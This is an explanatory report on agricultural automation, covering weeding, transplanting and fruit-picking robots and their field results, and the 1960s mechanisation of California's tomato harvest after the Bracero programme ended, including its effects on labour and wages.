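Braga Fresh reduced its three weeding crews from 25 people to 18 each and moved the other 21 people to harvesting and other work, where it was short of staff. Weeding hours fell much more than the headcount. If the crews weeded only the land that the farm's two lasers now cover, each person used to weed for about 2,350 hours a year, and the remaining work comes to about 1,020 hours for each of the 54 people left. Those 54 must have spent over half their time on something else or worked fewer weeks, and Western Growers doesn't say which. Running the lasers takes another 11,750 hours, or about six full-time jobs.

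The fall may be even larger, judging by the published follow-up times. A crew of 18 taking 12 to 15 minutes an acre needs 9 to 11 worker-hours a hectare, compared with the 29 implied by the farm's costs.

Triangle Farms used a contractor who supplied workers on H-2A visas, and it trained some of them to operate the laser. If a contractor brings fewer people into the country the next season, the farm hasn't dismissed anyone, and the lost wages don't show up in American unemployment figures.

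### Four workers in place of thirty

Bruce Rominger grows tomatoes for Campbell's and other processors in Yolo County, California. Machines have long harvested such tomatoes, but planting the seedlings took a crew of 30 contract labourers. In 2024 he bought a robotic transplanter that needs four employees. He told Hampton, in *Labor expenses push farmers to automate* (June 2026), that the machine had paid for itself within two years. Tomato prices had fallen three years in a row, and Rominger said they didn't justify the overtime premium that California law requires for long days.

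Hampton doesn't report what happened to the 30 labourers, and Rominger may not know either. They worked under contract, so they may have moved to another farm, worked fewer days that spring or left farm work.

His account is good evidence that the machine works on a commercial farm and that at least one buyer is satisfied, but it can't show how common such results are. It doesn't include the machine's price. It also leaves out the machine's speed and the area it planted, so the labour saved per hectare is unknown. Going from 30 people to 4 cuts the labour hours by 87 per cent if the transplanter is as fast as the crew was, but by 73 per cent if it is half as fast.

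A machine costing about half a million dollars could plausibly pay for itself in two planting seasons, not counting fuel and repairs. At a hypothetical wage of $25 an hour, employing 26 fewer people for 10-hour days would save $6,500 a day, or $260,000 over a 40-day season.

In one of the article's less dramatic cases, eight people now run a robotic potting line at a tree nursery in Yuba City, where 12 used to pot by hand. Hampton writes for the California Farm Bureau's newspaper, which has an interest in showing that labour laws push farms to automate, but he also quotes one of the workers losing out. Guadalupe Gonzalez, who leads a crew in Napa's vineyards, said growers were choosing machines more often and "People are working less."

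### Why these jobs come before picking

Weeding is easier to automate than fruit picking because a weeding machine views small plants from above in a fairly flat bed and only has to destroy weeds, while a picking robot has to pick fruit without damaging it. Stavros Vougioukas, who studies farm robots at the University of California, Davis, told Hampton that robots won't match skilled pickers at this "for the foreseeable future". Transplanting is also easier to automate than picking, because seedlings arrive in trays and are all about the same size.

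One weeding machine can also serve many crops. Carbon Robotics' machine needs a different model to protect onions than spinach, but it uses the same lasers for both, and a farm that sows salad leaves for much of the year can keep it in regular use. Walt Duflock of Western Growers told Agri-Pulse in 2023 that every fresh crop "needs its own robot" for harvesting, which makes the start-ups building them expensive relative to the size of their markets. He expected weeding, thinning and planting to keep improving first and harvesting to be "the last mile".

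A weeding machine that misses some weeds is still useful because a crew can follow it and remove the rest. A crew following a picking robot, however, has to search the same plants again for the fruit it left, and can't repair the fruit it bruised. Growers who mainly need more pickers also have a reason to automate weeding, because it frees workers for the harvest, as it did at Braga Fresh.

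## Robots that pick fruit

People still pick most fresh fruit by hand. At the peak of the season, strawberries need about 110 workers per 100 acres, or 2.7 per hectare, according to *Pedicel-Targeted Strawberry Harvesting via Imitation Learning on a Low-Cost Teleoperated Robotic Arm* (2026). Labour makes up about 28 per cent of the cost of growing premium apples in Washington State, and harvesting takes more labour than any other job. Bulk harvesting would bruise these fruits, so a machine has to pick them one fruit or one cluster at a time.

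### One pick, step by step

*A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with two arms, one above the other, on a trailer. An operator uses a tractor to tow it to a tree and line it up.

A fixed camera records the colour and distance of everything in front of the robot's arms. Software outlines the apples, estimates the centre of each and rules out those beyond the arms' reach. The upper arm picks the high fruit and the lower arm picks the rest. Each arm ends in a soft silicone suction cup, which stops 10 centimetres short of the apple, turns on the suction and moves forward slowly for one second. It approaches slowly because distance cameras are unreliable outdoors and a fast arm could knock the apple away before the cup seals. The cup can still grip if it is up to 1.5 centimetres off centre. It then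 turns 180 degrees to break the stem, because twisting takes less force than pulling and shakes the tree less. If a pressure sensor shows that the cup is still holding the apple, the arm swings back and drops it onto a foam-lined slope, and conveyors carry it to the bin.

This robot tries to pick every apple it can reach, without judging ripeness. That wouldn't work for strawberries, because each plant carries ripe and unripe fruit at the same time.

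The right way to detach a fruit also depends on the crop. Kiwifruit must lose their stems, which would puncture other fruit in the bin, while cherry tomatoes should keep the green calyx on top. Some strawberry tools hold the stalk instead of the fruit. The tool in *A Strawberry Harvesting Tool with Minimal Footprint* (Sorour, Heshmat and colleagues, 2025) traps the stalk with a bent steel rod and burns through it with a laser in about three seconds. The robot in *Pedicel-Targeted Strawberry Harvesting via Imitation Learning on a Low-Cost Teleoperated Robotic Arm* grips the stalk, twists and pulls. It learned the whole movement from recordings of people steering the arm, without separate programs for finding the fruit and planning a path.

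Grips also fail, and the robot has to detect this. *Vision-Based Early Fault Diagnosis and Self-Recovery for Strawberry Harvesting Robots* (2026) describes a gripper with a tiny camera that detected an empty grip or an unripe berry about 90 per cent of the time. When a berry started to slip, which left very little time to react, the robot managed a second attempt in 81 per cent of cases.

### How small losses add up

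The share of a crop that a robot harvests is roughly

share seen × share of those within reach × share of those picked intact.

If a robot has a 90 per cent success rate at each of three stages, it harvests 73 per cent of the crop (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To harvest 90 per cent, it would need a success rate of about 96.5 per cent at every stage.

In *Robotic Strawberry Harvesting with Robust Vision and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bashir, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how many strawberries a robot lost at each stage of picking after it had found them. The robot tried to pick 281 strawberries in a research greenhouse in Texas. It reached 96.6 per cent of them, gripped and pulled 91.3 per cent, and got 84.3 per cent into the basket. It lost more berries after the pull than during the approach, probably because it used a general-purpose gripper.

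These percentages leave out berries that the camera never found. The apple robot's success rate, 80 per cent of attempts, likewise leaves out apples it couldn't see or reach. Zhu and colleagues call this rate a conservative lower bound on the share of apples harvested, since the robot can try again after a miss. That holds for the apples it tries to pick, but the share of the whole crop could be lower.

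Stavros Vougioukas, a farm-robot engineer at the University of California, Davis, considers fruit hidden by leaves the greatest challenge. In UC Davis' *Stavros Vougioukas on the Future of Farm Robotics*, he gives the example of a robot whose cameras miss 30 per cent of the fruit. If it picked 80 per cent of the rest, it would harvest 56 per cent of the crop. Human pickers miss very little because they move their heads and push leaves aside. Researchers have tried moving the camera, adding more cameras and blowing the leaves about. Vougioukas says the results of moving the leaves are inconclusive, and extra cameras need more computing power.

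### Recent field tests

The table below compares the apple and strawberry tests with two others from 2026. *CLASP* (2026) describes a robot that picks blueberries by the cluster, and *Force Sensor-Based Picking Pattern Analysis and Two-Jaw Gripper Design for Cherry Tomato* (2026) describes one that picks tomatoes in a greenhouse. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Crop and site | Attempts | Successful | Seconds per attempt | Damage |
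|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples, two commercial orchards, Washington State | 1,738 | 80.0% | 7.5 per arm | 2.4–4.9% bruised |
| Strawberries, research greenhouse, Texas | 281 | 84.3% | over 11 | – |
| Blueberry clusters, research farm, Georgia | 25 | 92% | – | – |
| Cherry tomatoes, commercial greenhouse, Abu Dhabi | 50 | 85.0% | 8.4 | 2.0% |

All the success rates are between 80 and 92 per cent, but three of the four tests were small. The tomato figure can't be a simple count, since 85 per cent of 50 is 42.5. The apple test is the most informative, although Zhu and colleagues scored only 195 selected stops from sessions that covered about 250 trees. They excluded stops made while they were still calibrating or adjusting the robot.

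The researchers also examined the harvested apples more closely than most studies do. In Michigan, 91.2 per cent of the robot's apples made Extra Fancy, the top American grade, compared with 98.0 per cent of apples that people had picked and sent through the robot's conveyors. The whole difference came from Pink Lady apples, whose top-grade share fell from 98.6 per cent when picked by hand to 84.7 per cent when picked by the robot. EverCrisp apples did equally well either way. The researchers suspect that Pink Lady is more sensitive to suction and twisting.

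Apples from Washington spent a month in cold storage before inspection. Bruising was low, though higher than the 1.3 per cent among hand-picked fruit. Punctures were more common, affecting 12 to 19 per cent of robot-picked apples and 6.5 per cent of hand-picked ones. About a third of the robot-picked apples had lost their stems. The arms did less damage at nearly full speed than at 60 per cent of full speed, but with fewer than 200 apples in each group, that may well be chance.

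An older single-armed robot from the same research group picked 52 per cent of the apples it tried, in work published in 2022, and its successor picked 65 to 82 per cent, depending on the orchard. *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (2025) reports about 80 per cent in two orchards in 2024. The latest robot is probably better than that one despite the similar result, because the 2024 figure included apples that took several attempts to pick.

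### Why the kiwifruit robot stalled

A New Zealand project that began in 2014 aimed to harvest more than 80 per cent of the available kiwifruit, with each robot arm picking one fruit per second. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (Bell, 2019) explains why the project's four-armed robot fell short. The results are now dated, but few other projects have examined their failures in such detail.

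In 2016 the robot picked 51.5 per cent of the fruit and damaged 11.4 per cent. Two years later it picked 56 per cent, dropped 9 per cent and left 35 per cent on the vine. The team had improved the image-recognition software considerably in between, but this had little effect on the harvest.

Bell surveyed the fruit that the robot had left behind, which was 35 per cent of the crop. Branches, wires and beams blocked the arm from reaching 67 per cent of this fruit, leaves hid only 3 per cent, and the remaining 30 per cent looked pickable. Obstacles therefore kept the robot from picking about 23 per cent of the crop. Even if it had picked everything else, it would have harvested only 77 per cent, below the target.

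Kiwifruit also grow in clusters and lean on one another. The robot took one pair of pictures and then picked several fruits, but each pick could move the others, so the pictures were soon out of date. Its hand was much bigger than a kiwifruit and sometimes knocked neighbouring fruit down.

Bell then built a second robot with a more flexible arm that could get around some of the obstacles. Its picking hand could reach just over 80 per cent of the fruit, compared with under 70 per cent for the first robot. The other stages still had almost no room for error.

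By June 2025, a team in New Zealand had begun preliminary orchard trials of a soft, 3D-printed kiwifruit gripper (University of Waikato, *Technology aimed to help horticulture sector harvesting*, 2025). A year later, growers were still recruiting seasonal workers for the harvest (NZKGI, *New Zealand kiwifruit harvest underway as first crop picked*, 2026).

### Slower than people

*CLASP* compares its blueberry gripper with a human picker. Without the rest of the robot to slow it down, the gripper harvested 32 berries a minute, 90 per cent of them ripe. The human picker harvested 55 a minute, 98 per cent of them ripe. Counting only ripe berries, the gripper worked at 53 per cent of the human rate.

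The gap in picking speed between robots and people is wider for strawberries. Sorour and colleagues cite a human rate of one berry every 1.2 seconds. Bashir and colleagues' robot spent about 11.3 seconds moving on each attempt, not counting pauses to look and grip. Allowing for failed attempts, it spent roughly 13 seconds moving per berry picked, about 11 times as long as a human picker takes.

A robot can make up for some of this by working longer. Sorour and colleagues say that a person can keep up the 1.2-second pace for no more than four hours, picking 12,000 berries in that time. A robot that takes six seconds per berry picks the same number in 20 hours. Their tool took 5.56 seconds per berry, but only in an indoor demonstration on 11 strawberries. The comparison also favors the robot because pickers work for more than four hours. If a person worked four more hours at half the pace,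 the robot would need to pick a berry every four seconds to match that one worker in its 20 hours.

An apple-picking robot with two arms, each taking 7.5 seconds per attempt, could make about 960 attempts an hour and harvest 765 apples if neither arm ever had to wait. A person who takes two seconds per apple would pick 1,800 in an hour. The robot's real rate would be lower, because the operator has to move it from tree to tree.

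Vougioukas says that a $250,000 machine isn't cost-effective if it is only as fast as one or two people. The rule for when a robot pays gives a similar answer. A machine at that price that lasted six years, needed $20,000 of upkeep a year and worked 600 hours in a ten-week harvest would cost about $103 an hour, plus $25 for the operator. If pickers also cost $25 an hour, the machine would have to do the work of about five of them to break even. If it ran 20 hours a day, it would work 1,200 hours and need to replace about three.

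Adding a second arm to the 2024 apple robot cut the time per attempt from 8.29 seconds to 5.97, although two fully independent arms would have taken 4.15. The arms shared a vacuum pump, and each sometimes had to wait. Zhu and colleagues have since improved the coordination, and in an indoor test without real fruit, their two arms with one pump were only 3.7 per cent slower than two arms with a pump each. They propose mounting several pairs of arms on both sides of a self-driving vehicle, which would spread the cost of the vehicle and its supervisor over more fruit.

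### Changing the plant to suit the robot

Growers can make fruit easier for robots to pick by changing how the crop grows. T&G Global, a New Zealand apple company, planted dense orchards and trained the trees into flat walls before it used a picking robot, according to Growing Produce's *Robotic Apple Harvester Makes Debut in New Zealand*. In a flat tree, fewer apples hide behind branches, and the robot's arm doesn't have to reach as far.

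But the American apple tests don't show a clear benefit. Zhu and colleagues' robot succeeded in about 80 per cent of attempts both in a flat fruiting wall and in rows of tall, narrow trees. The orchards grew different varieties, which may have hidden an effect. A flat canopy should also help mainly by letting the robot see more apples, which a success rate per attempt doesn't measure.

Some supports create new obstacles. The wires and beams that hold up New Zealand kiwifruit vines were involved in about a third of the cases of fruit left behind in Bell's survey, even though the fruit hangs from an overhead frame, which seems ideal for a robot working from below.

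Strawberries grown on raised table-tops hang where a robot's picking tool can reach them from below, without pushing through leaves or going down to the ground. Greenhouses add level paths, shelter from wind and rain, and a longer season. These changes also help human pickers, so growers may make them even if they never use robots. Robots then have to perform better to compete with human pickers.

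A grower of EverCrisp apples could use the suction robot with little loss of quality, but a Pink Lady grower would lose top-grade fruit. Breeders could select for tougher skin, longer stalks or fruit that hangs clear of the leaves. But apple orchards last for many years, so most growers can adopt new varieties and tree shapes only gradually.

### Companies that tried to sell picking robots

In 2019, T&G used a robot from Abundant Robotics, a Californian company, to pick apples in what the companies called the world's first commercial robotic harvest. Supermarket News' *WORLD'S FIRST COMMERCIAL ROBOTIC HARVEST* mentions that T&G's parent company, BayWa, had also invested in Abundant. Abundant closed in 2021 after failing to raise enough money to turn its prototypes into a production machine.

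Other start-ups sold themselves to indoor farming companies. AppHarvest, a Kentucky greenhouse company, bought the tomato-robot developer Root AI in 2021 and went bankrupt in 2023. Bowery Farming bought the strawberry-robot company Traptic in 2022 and closed in 2024. Selling to a grower gave each start-up a first customer but made its robots dependent on the survival of a single business.

A company that makes picking robots has to pay engineers all year but can test in a given orchard for only a few weeks. Growers may have to replant their orchards before the robots work well, and the company may no longer exist when the new trees mature.

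There were more than 400 crop-robot companies in September 2026, according to Monterey County NOW's *Crop robotics is growing fast, but many U.S. companies are stuck*. The article, which reports on an industry study, describes high turnover among the companies and lists harvesting among the obstacles to growing beyond a small scale. Hampton found in June 2026 that people still harvested most of California's fresh produce. A few pilot machines may pick fruit for sale, but they have not yet replaced a noticeable share of the harvest workforce.

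### What is left for the crew

Vougioukas hopes that robots will eventually pick perhaps half of an apple crop and people the rest, though he expects this to take more than two or three years. He thinks robots could replace up to 50 per cent of harvest labour, depending on how much of the fruit they can pick. An employee of Advanced.farm, a company developing a strawberry harvester, told the Californian news site Lookout that crews might shrink by about half and spend their time sorting and packing.

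A robot that picks half the fruit saves less than half the picking labour if the remaining fruit takes longer to pick:

labour still needed = share of fruit left × time per remaining fruit ÷ normal time per fruit.

If a robot picks half the apples, and each of the hidden or awkwardly placed ones that remain takes 50 per cent longer to pick than average, the crew still needs 0.5 × 1.5 = 75 per cent of its original hours. The robot then saves only 25 per cent of the crew's hours, before counting its operator's time.

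This would also disrupt piece rates, which pay workers by the amount they pick. In the same example, a picker would pick a third fewer apples an hour, so the grower would have to raise the rate per apple by 50 per cent to keep hourly earnings the same. Vougioukas expects orchards to face this problem "pretty soon".

### Machines that help pickers

A simpler approach is to leave the picking to people and automate the work around it. Vougioukas's team built a robot that carries trays in strawberry fields. Normally pickers walk or run to the end of the row with each full tray and come back with an empty one. The robot uses wireless signals from the workers to locate them and predict when each will need it.

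Vougioukas estimates that such harvest aids might replace 15 to 25 per cent of farm labour. The saving depends on how much time pickers spend on tasks other than picking. If walking takes a fifth of the working day, removing it would let four people do the work of five. The estimate is therefore plausible for strawberries but would be too high for a crop where pickers rarely leave the row.

Harvest aids have a large practical advantage over picking robots because they don't have to find or handle fruit. If a tray robot breaks down, the pickers can carry the trays themselves, whereas a grower whose picking robot breaks down mid-harvest has to find a crew at short notice. Other aids include self-propelled platforms that raise workers to the upper branches without ladders. Hampton reports that these have become more common in California. According to Rural News Group, the University of Waikato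 developed an electronic bin to make kiwifruit picking less strenuous, with support from the exporter Zespri.

On these estimates, a tray robot could save as much labour as a far more complicated machine that picks only the easier half of the crop. The tray robot may also let older workers stay in the job longer, which would ease a labour shortage without reducing the number of workers a farm needs.

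### Did automation displace workers on 16 fruit farms?

Researchers at the University of California, Davis studied 16 fruit-tree operations over three years to see how automation changed the work. In a university press release, *The Assumption About Farm Automation That May Be Wrong*, Quinton (2026) reports that automation "doesn't displace workers" but changes how people do the work and still depends on human knowledge.

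The lead author's wider project covers tree fruit in California, Washington and other states. It aims to find out how farm technology affects jobs and local economies, about which little is known, according to UC Davis' *Labor, Automation, and AgTech*.

Studying a few farms closely is a good way to learn how jobs change, because workers can explain what a machine gets wrong, who corrects it and which skills they still need. The finding that automation relies on workers' knowledge also fits the field tests above, in which people had to position the apple robot and drive the blueberry robot by remote control.

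The claim about displacement needs different evidence. Researchers would have to compare the change in hours worked on farms that automated with the change on similar farms that didn't, and trace the seasonal workers whom the automated farms stopped hiring. Remaining employees can describe how their own jobs changed, but they may not know what happened to workers who weren't rehired.

Sixteen operations are also too few to rule out a moderate loss of jobs, because harvest labour varies with the size of the crop. If the change in labour over the study had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across farms, the average for 16 farms would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way (1.96 × 30 ÷ √16). Even if the average showed no change, it would be hard to exclude a 15 per cent fall caused by automation, which is the lower end of Vougioukas's estimate for harvest aids.

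The study therefore shows that a farm can automate without dismissing workers, but not that automation leaves total employment unchanged. It is even weaker evidence about picking robots, because people still did most of the picking in 2026. A farm that automates its spraying or sorting may move those workers to the harvest, as Braga Fresh did with its weeding crews. If robots did half the picking, the harvest would no longer have jobs for them.

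## The tomato harvester and the end of the Bracero programme in the 1960s

Picking robots have replaced few harvest workers so far, but in about five years in the 1960s, a much simpler machine took over almost all of California's harvest of processing tomatoes, which are canned or made into sauce and ketchup. The switch came just after the United States stopped admitting the Mexican workers who had picked most of the crop, so economists have used the episode to study whether a shortage of farm labour leads to higher wages or to more machines.

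### The Bracero programme

The Bracero programme was a series of agreements between the United States and Mexico that let American farms employ Mexican workers, known as braceros, usually on contracts of six weeks to six months. It began in 1942 as a wartime measure and grew to supply almost half a million workers a year. Critics said that braceros held down the wages of American farmworkers. In March 1962 the Kennedy administration made braceros less attractive to employers by raising the wage farmers had to offer them, and the programme ended on 31 December 1964. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) treat these changes as an experiment in improving the farm labour market by excluding foreign workers.

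The government had little evidence that the experiment would work. According to Clemens and colleagues, it relied mainly on a 1959 commission that collected anecdotes about underpaid braceros but didn't use the official figures on farm wages. Tomato growers expected to lose 80 per cent of their pickers, according to UC Davis' *tomato harvester*.

### A machine and a tomato to suit it

Jack Hanna, a plant scientist at the University of California, Davis, had recognised by 1942 that mechanical harvesting would need tomatoes that ripened together and survived rough handling. He and Coby Lorenzen, an engineer, began developing a harvester in 1949, according to Invention & Technology. A local manufacturer, Blackwelder, was selling the machine by 1961 and recommended using it with a tough new tomato, VF-145.

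*The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting* (Huffman, 2012) describes an early machine that cut each plant at soil level, lifted it and shook the fruit off the vine. Because it harvested in bulk, twelve people rode on the machine to sort what it had picked. They removed green or damaged tomatoes and clods of earth, along with what de la Peña (2013) calls "the occasional snake or mouse". Conveyors carried the rest to bins on a trailer alongside.

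Huffman writes that the expected end of the Bracero programme spurred research on the tomato harvester. That expectation may have hurried the last stages, but Hanna and Lorenzen started 15 years before the programme ended, and farms employed far more braceros during the 1950s than in the late 1940s. The labour shortage explains growers' purchases of the harvester better than its invention.

### Five years to replace hand picking

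In 1961, 25 machines harvested about 0.5 per cent of California's tomatoes, according to *Contradictory Impacts*, an article from The Henry Ford, an American museum. Between 1965 and 1966 the number of machines rose from 250 to 512. Their share of the crop rose from 20 to 70 per cent over the same period, and reached 99.9 per cent by 1970. *Economic Impacts on Consumers, Growers, and Processors Resulting from Mechanical Tomato Harvesting*, by Kim, Schaible and colleagues, puts the 1961 share higher, at 4 per cent, but also shows that the change was nearly complete by 1969.

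The labour saving came in two steps. The table converts Huffman's figures from American tons to tonnes. The last column shows how much output would have to grow for harvest employment to stay the same.

| Method | Sorters per machine | Hours per tonne | Output needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand picking, 1950s | – | 5.8 | – |
| Early harvester | 12 | 3.2 | 1.8 times |
| Harvester with electronic sorting | 2–4 | 0.44 | 13 times |

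Huffman calls the first step a 60 per cent reduction, but his figures give 45 per cent. The lower number fits better with a 1967 report, cited by Clemens and colleagues, that the machines roughly doubled the harvest per worker. The second step began in the mid-1970s, when manufacturers added sensors that detected ripe tomatoes by colour and air jets that separated them from the rest.

### Displacement and productivity

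At first, output grew fast enough to make up for the fall in labour per tonne. Kim and colleagues report that California's tomato area rose from 130,000 acres (53,000 hectares) in 1960 to 270,000 acres (109,000 hectares) in 1977, a 2.08-fold increase. The early machines cut labour per tonne to 0.55 times its original level, so even if yields hadn't changed, total harvest labour would have been 0.55 × 2.08 = 1.14 times its original level.

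That calculation credits the harvester with all the growth in output, though demand for tomato products would probably have grown without it. In the simulation that Kim and colleagues build on, which compares the industry with and without the machine, the harvester adds 30,000 to 85,000 acres. If those gains applied in 1977, the area without the machine would have been 185,000 to 240,000 acres, and the productivity effect would be an increase of 12 to 46 per cent. With labour per tonne at 0.55 of its hand-picking level, harvest employment would then be 20 to 38 per cent lower than it would have been with hand picking. The displacement effect was therefore larger than the productivity effect, but the extra output offset part of the 45 per cent fall in labour per tonne.

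Electronic sorting greatly reduced the hours of harvest work, even though output grew. Huffman puts California's output at 3 million tons in 1965 and about 12 million in 2010. Picking the 1965 crop by hand would have taken 15.9 million hours. Harvesting four times as much with electronic sorters takes 4.8 million hours, 70 per cent less. Some of California's growth came at the expense of other states, whose share of American output fell from 31 per cent to 4 per cent.

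Comparing the harvester with continued hand picking may overstate the job losses if growers couldn't have found enough pickers. FERN, an American food and farming news organisation, reports one account in which the harvester kept production in California that would otherwise have moved to Mexico. If so, even a small machine crew meant more jobs than California would otherwise have had. The former pickers still lost work, unless they followed the crop south.

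### Who lost work and who gained it

The braceros lost their jobs because the law changed, before machines had taken over the harvest. In 1965, the first season without the programme, workers still picked about 80 per cent of the tomatoes by hand, but a year later they picked 30 per cent that way. If the two crops were the same size, hand-picking work fell by more than 60 per cent in one year, while work on the machines rose to three and a half times its 1965 level. Total harvest hours fell by a quarter. Americans who replaced the braceros in 1965 may therefore have kept the job for only a season or two.

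Sorting crews included women and older teenagers, and sorters earned less than hand pickers. They worked standing on a moving platform, which was easier than stooping over the plants. A larger crop also needed more people to haul it and process it in canneries, and in the simulation this extra work offset much of the loss in harvest jobs. The new jobs did not necessarily go to the people who had lost harvest work, since a picker who travelled from farm to farm might not live near a cannery or be able to work there all season.

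William Metzler, an agricultural economist at Berkeley, reported that mechanisation had shortened farmworkers' working year and that many farm families had come to rely on welfare for part of the year. His remarks concern mechanisation generally, not just tomatoes. They appear in *No Hands Touch the Land*, an article in the activist magazine Science for the People, which opposed research into mechanisation.

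Many growers also stopped growing tomatoes, and production became more concentrated, because a harvester was profitable only on a large area. FERN says that the machines soon displaced 80 per cent of the state's tomato growers. Other figures show a fall of only about a fifth, from 1,072 growers in 1964 to 845 in 1975, while the average planting rose from 53 hectares to 143. The larger estimate may start from an earlier year, when there were more small growers.

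### Did farm wages rise?

If braceros had held wages down, removing them should have raised wages most in the states that had employed the most. Clemens and colleagues searched government archives for the number of braceros in each state and compared three groups of states. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros had made up more than 20 per cent of seasonal hired farmworkers in 1955. A second group had employed a smaller share of braceros, and a third had employed none.

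Farm wages rose in all three groups after 1964. They rose at similar rates in the states with many braceros and those with few, and somewhat faster in the states with none. The main statistical test used each state's exact share of braceros:

farm wage = state's usual level + national level in that quarter + effect × (braceros' share in 1955, counted only after 1964).

The estimates control for lasting differences between states and for inflation, seasons and anything else that affected the whole country equally. In a state where 30 per cent of seasonal workers had been braceros, ending the programme lowered the hourly wage by an estimated 2.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent range from a fall of about 6 per cent to a rise of about 1.4 per cent. The researchers calculated that wages in such a state would have risen 12 per cent if farms had changed nothing, or 3 per cent if they had only bought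 more of their usual equipment. Both predictions fall outside the 95 per cent range, so the data rule them out.

The result for jobs is less precise. Clemens and colleagues found no significant increase in domestic seasonal employment, but their main estimate is consistent with an increase of up to about 3,300 domestic workers in a state where braceros made up 30 per cent of seasonal workers. Across six such states, that would be nearly 20,000 jobs. The Secretary of Labor claimed in 1966 that tens of thousands of jobs had gone to Americans, and the low end of that claim is only slightly above this upper limit.

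Clemens and colleagues argue that Mexicans without papers did not simply take the braceros' places. More than 99.5 per cent of the braceros who came in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning home, and border arrests didn't rise much in the next few years. A wider count of hired workers, which includes those without papers, is also consistent with little replacement, though it is missing for 11 of 46 states.

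Another possibility is that the braceros held wages down everywhere, because even a farmer in Vermont could threaten to bring some in. Ending the programme would then have raised wages in every state, and a comparison between states would not show it. The researchers point out that the threat would have been more believable in states that already had a few braceros. Dropping the states with none makes no difference to the result. This answers the objection reasonably well, but it can't rule out a national effect that was equally strong in states with few braceros and states with many.

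State averages can also hide wage rises in individual crops. If wages rose 10 per cent in crops that accounted for a tenth of a state's farm work, the state average would rise only 1 per cent, which is within the range of the estimate. A separate study by the economist Wise found that ending the programme would raise wages in Californian winter melons by 67 per cent and cut output by 23 per cent, according to Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017). In a longer version of their paper, Clemens and colleagues object that Wise simulated what might happen in two crops and didn't measure what happened after 1964. That is a fair reason to question the size of Wise's estimates, but the state averages still can't show that wages stayed flat in every bracero crop, which would be surprising.

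### Machines, or fewer strawberries

Clemens and colleagues explain why wages did not rise after the programme ended with a model in which some farms harvest by hand and others by machine. A farmer close to switching won't pay pickers much more than they already earn, because a machine would then be cheaper. When workers leave, farmers switch more fields to machines, and the remaining pickers earn about what they did before.

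California's tomato growers mechanised suddenly after the Bracero programme ended in 1964, but there was no similar jump in Ohio, which had almost no braceros. This fits well with the idea that losing bracero labour led growers to mechanise, but the comparison is suggestive at best because only these two states had figures over time.

Growers cut production of crops for which no good machine existed. In the states that had relied on braceros, output of tomatoes and cotton, which machines could harvest, dipped only briefly. Output of sugar beets, which growers could only partly mechanise, fell further and took longer to recover. Production fell sharply and stayed low in five of six other crops, a group that included asparagus, strawberries and lettuce. *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture* (Runsten and LeVeen, 1981) reports that strawberry farms in California turned to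 sharecropping, lettuce and lemon growers reorganised their crews, and white asparagus production left the state.

Votes in Congress are good evidence against the reverse explanation, that growers let the programme die because they no longer needed it. Representatives of states that depended on braceros supported the programme to the end, and support collapsed in 1963 only among those from other states.

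### Did the shortage produce new inventions?

The tomato harvester already existed when the braceros left. In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, San (2023) asked whether their departure also led people to invent machines for other crops. He studied 16 crops. In 1964, the share of seasonal work done by foreigners ranged from 2 per cent in tobacco to 55 per cent in lettuce. A program searched the text of American patents for harvesting and mowing machines and assigned each patent to the first of the 16 crops it mentioned, which gave 2,563 patents between 1948 and 1985.

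After 1964, patents increased more for the crops that had lost more workers. Each additional percentage point in a crop's foreign share of labour was associated with 3.3 per cent more patents a year, or 2.3 per cent when San weighted patents by later citations. A crop whose foreign share was 16 points higher, a typical difference in the sample, gained almost three extra patents a year on a base of about four. The effect was stronger for labour-intensive tasks.

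Patents began rising almost as soon as the programme ended, sooner than most inventions could have been developed. San accepts that some were probably ready or nearly ready, and that the labour shortage prompted their inventors to patent them. But the gap in patenting between crops lasted for at least 15 years, and a backlog of nearly finished machines would have run out well before then.

With only 16 crops, the result could reflect some other trend that favoured the crops braceros picked. San found no sign of such a trend before 1965. He then repeated the analysis using only the differences in foreign labour predicted by each crop's distance from Mexico, and the estimate rose to 4.9 per cent. When he used the Mexican share of the local population in 1940 as the predictor instead, the estimate was 3.0 per cent and only marginally significant. These checks support the result, but any other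 change in farming near the border after 1964 would affect them too.

A patent does not guarantee a working harvester. Lettuce had the largest share of foreign labour of any crop in the study, and nearly half a century later Huffman described crews still cutting iceberg lettuce by hand. San also found that farmland lost more value in counties that had depended more on braceros, at least within participating states. New technology did not make up for the lost workers, even for landowners.

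### A very high return, and no compensation

Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, compared the harvester's benefits with what public and private researchers had spent to develop it. They estimated the gross social return at around 1,000 per cent, and found that the net return was still highly favourable after subtracting enough to compensate displaced workers for their lost wages. The workers received no compensation, which Schmitz and Seckler attributed to tomato pickers having no organisation that could demand it.

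The return can be this high because the research cost so little compared with the value of the crop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $1 million of research brings gains of $10 million but costs pickers $4 million in wages. After paying for the research and fully compensating the pickers, everyone else would still be $5 million ahead. Without compensation, the pickers would lose $4 million and everyone else would be $9 million ahead.

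The net figure depends on which workers' losses are included. The braceros would have lost their jobs even without the machine, so one could leave them out and count only the people who would have picked tomatoes after 1964. Schmitz and Seckler also wrote before electronic sorting, so they couldn't have included most of the sorters who later lost their jobs.

Kim and colleagues estimated that consumers gained $297 million to $733 million from the harvester between 1960 and 1977, depending on how expensive hand labour would otherwise have become. They estimated that growers gained $70 million to $197 million, and processors about the same. Processors gained because a few firms bought nearly all the tomatoes and could hold prices down. The growers' share is the least certain. An earlier study, using a different assumption about how the harvester changed supply, estimated that growers lost $62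 million in the scenario with the cheapest labour. Neither set of figures subtracts the cost to displaced workers.

### The lawsuit against the University of California

Because the university had helped develop the harvester, critics asked why taxpayers were paying for research that put farmworkers out of work. In 1979 farmworkers and the California Agrarian Action Project, which supported small farmers and the rural poor, sued the university, arguing that its work on mechanisation favoured large agricultural businesses and harmed small farmers, labourers and consumers. Around the same time, the US Secretary of Agriculture cancelled federal funding for research on labour-saving technology in California, according to Runsten and LeVeen.

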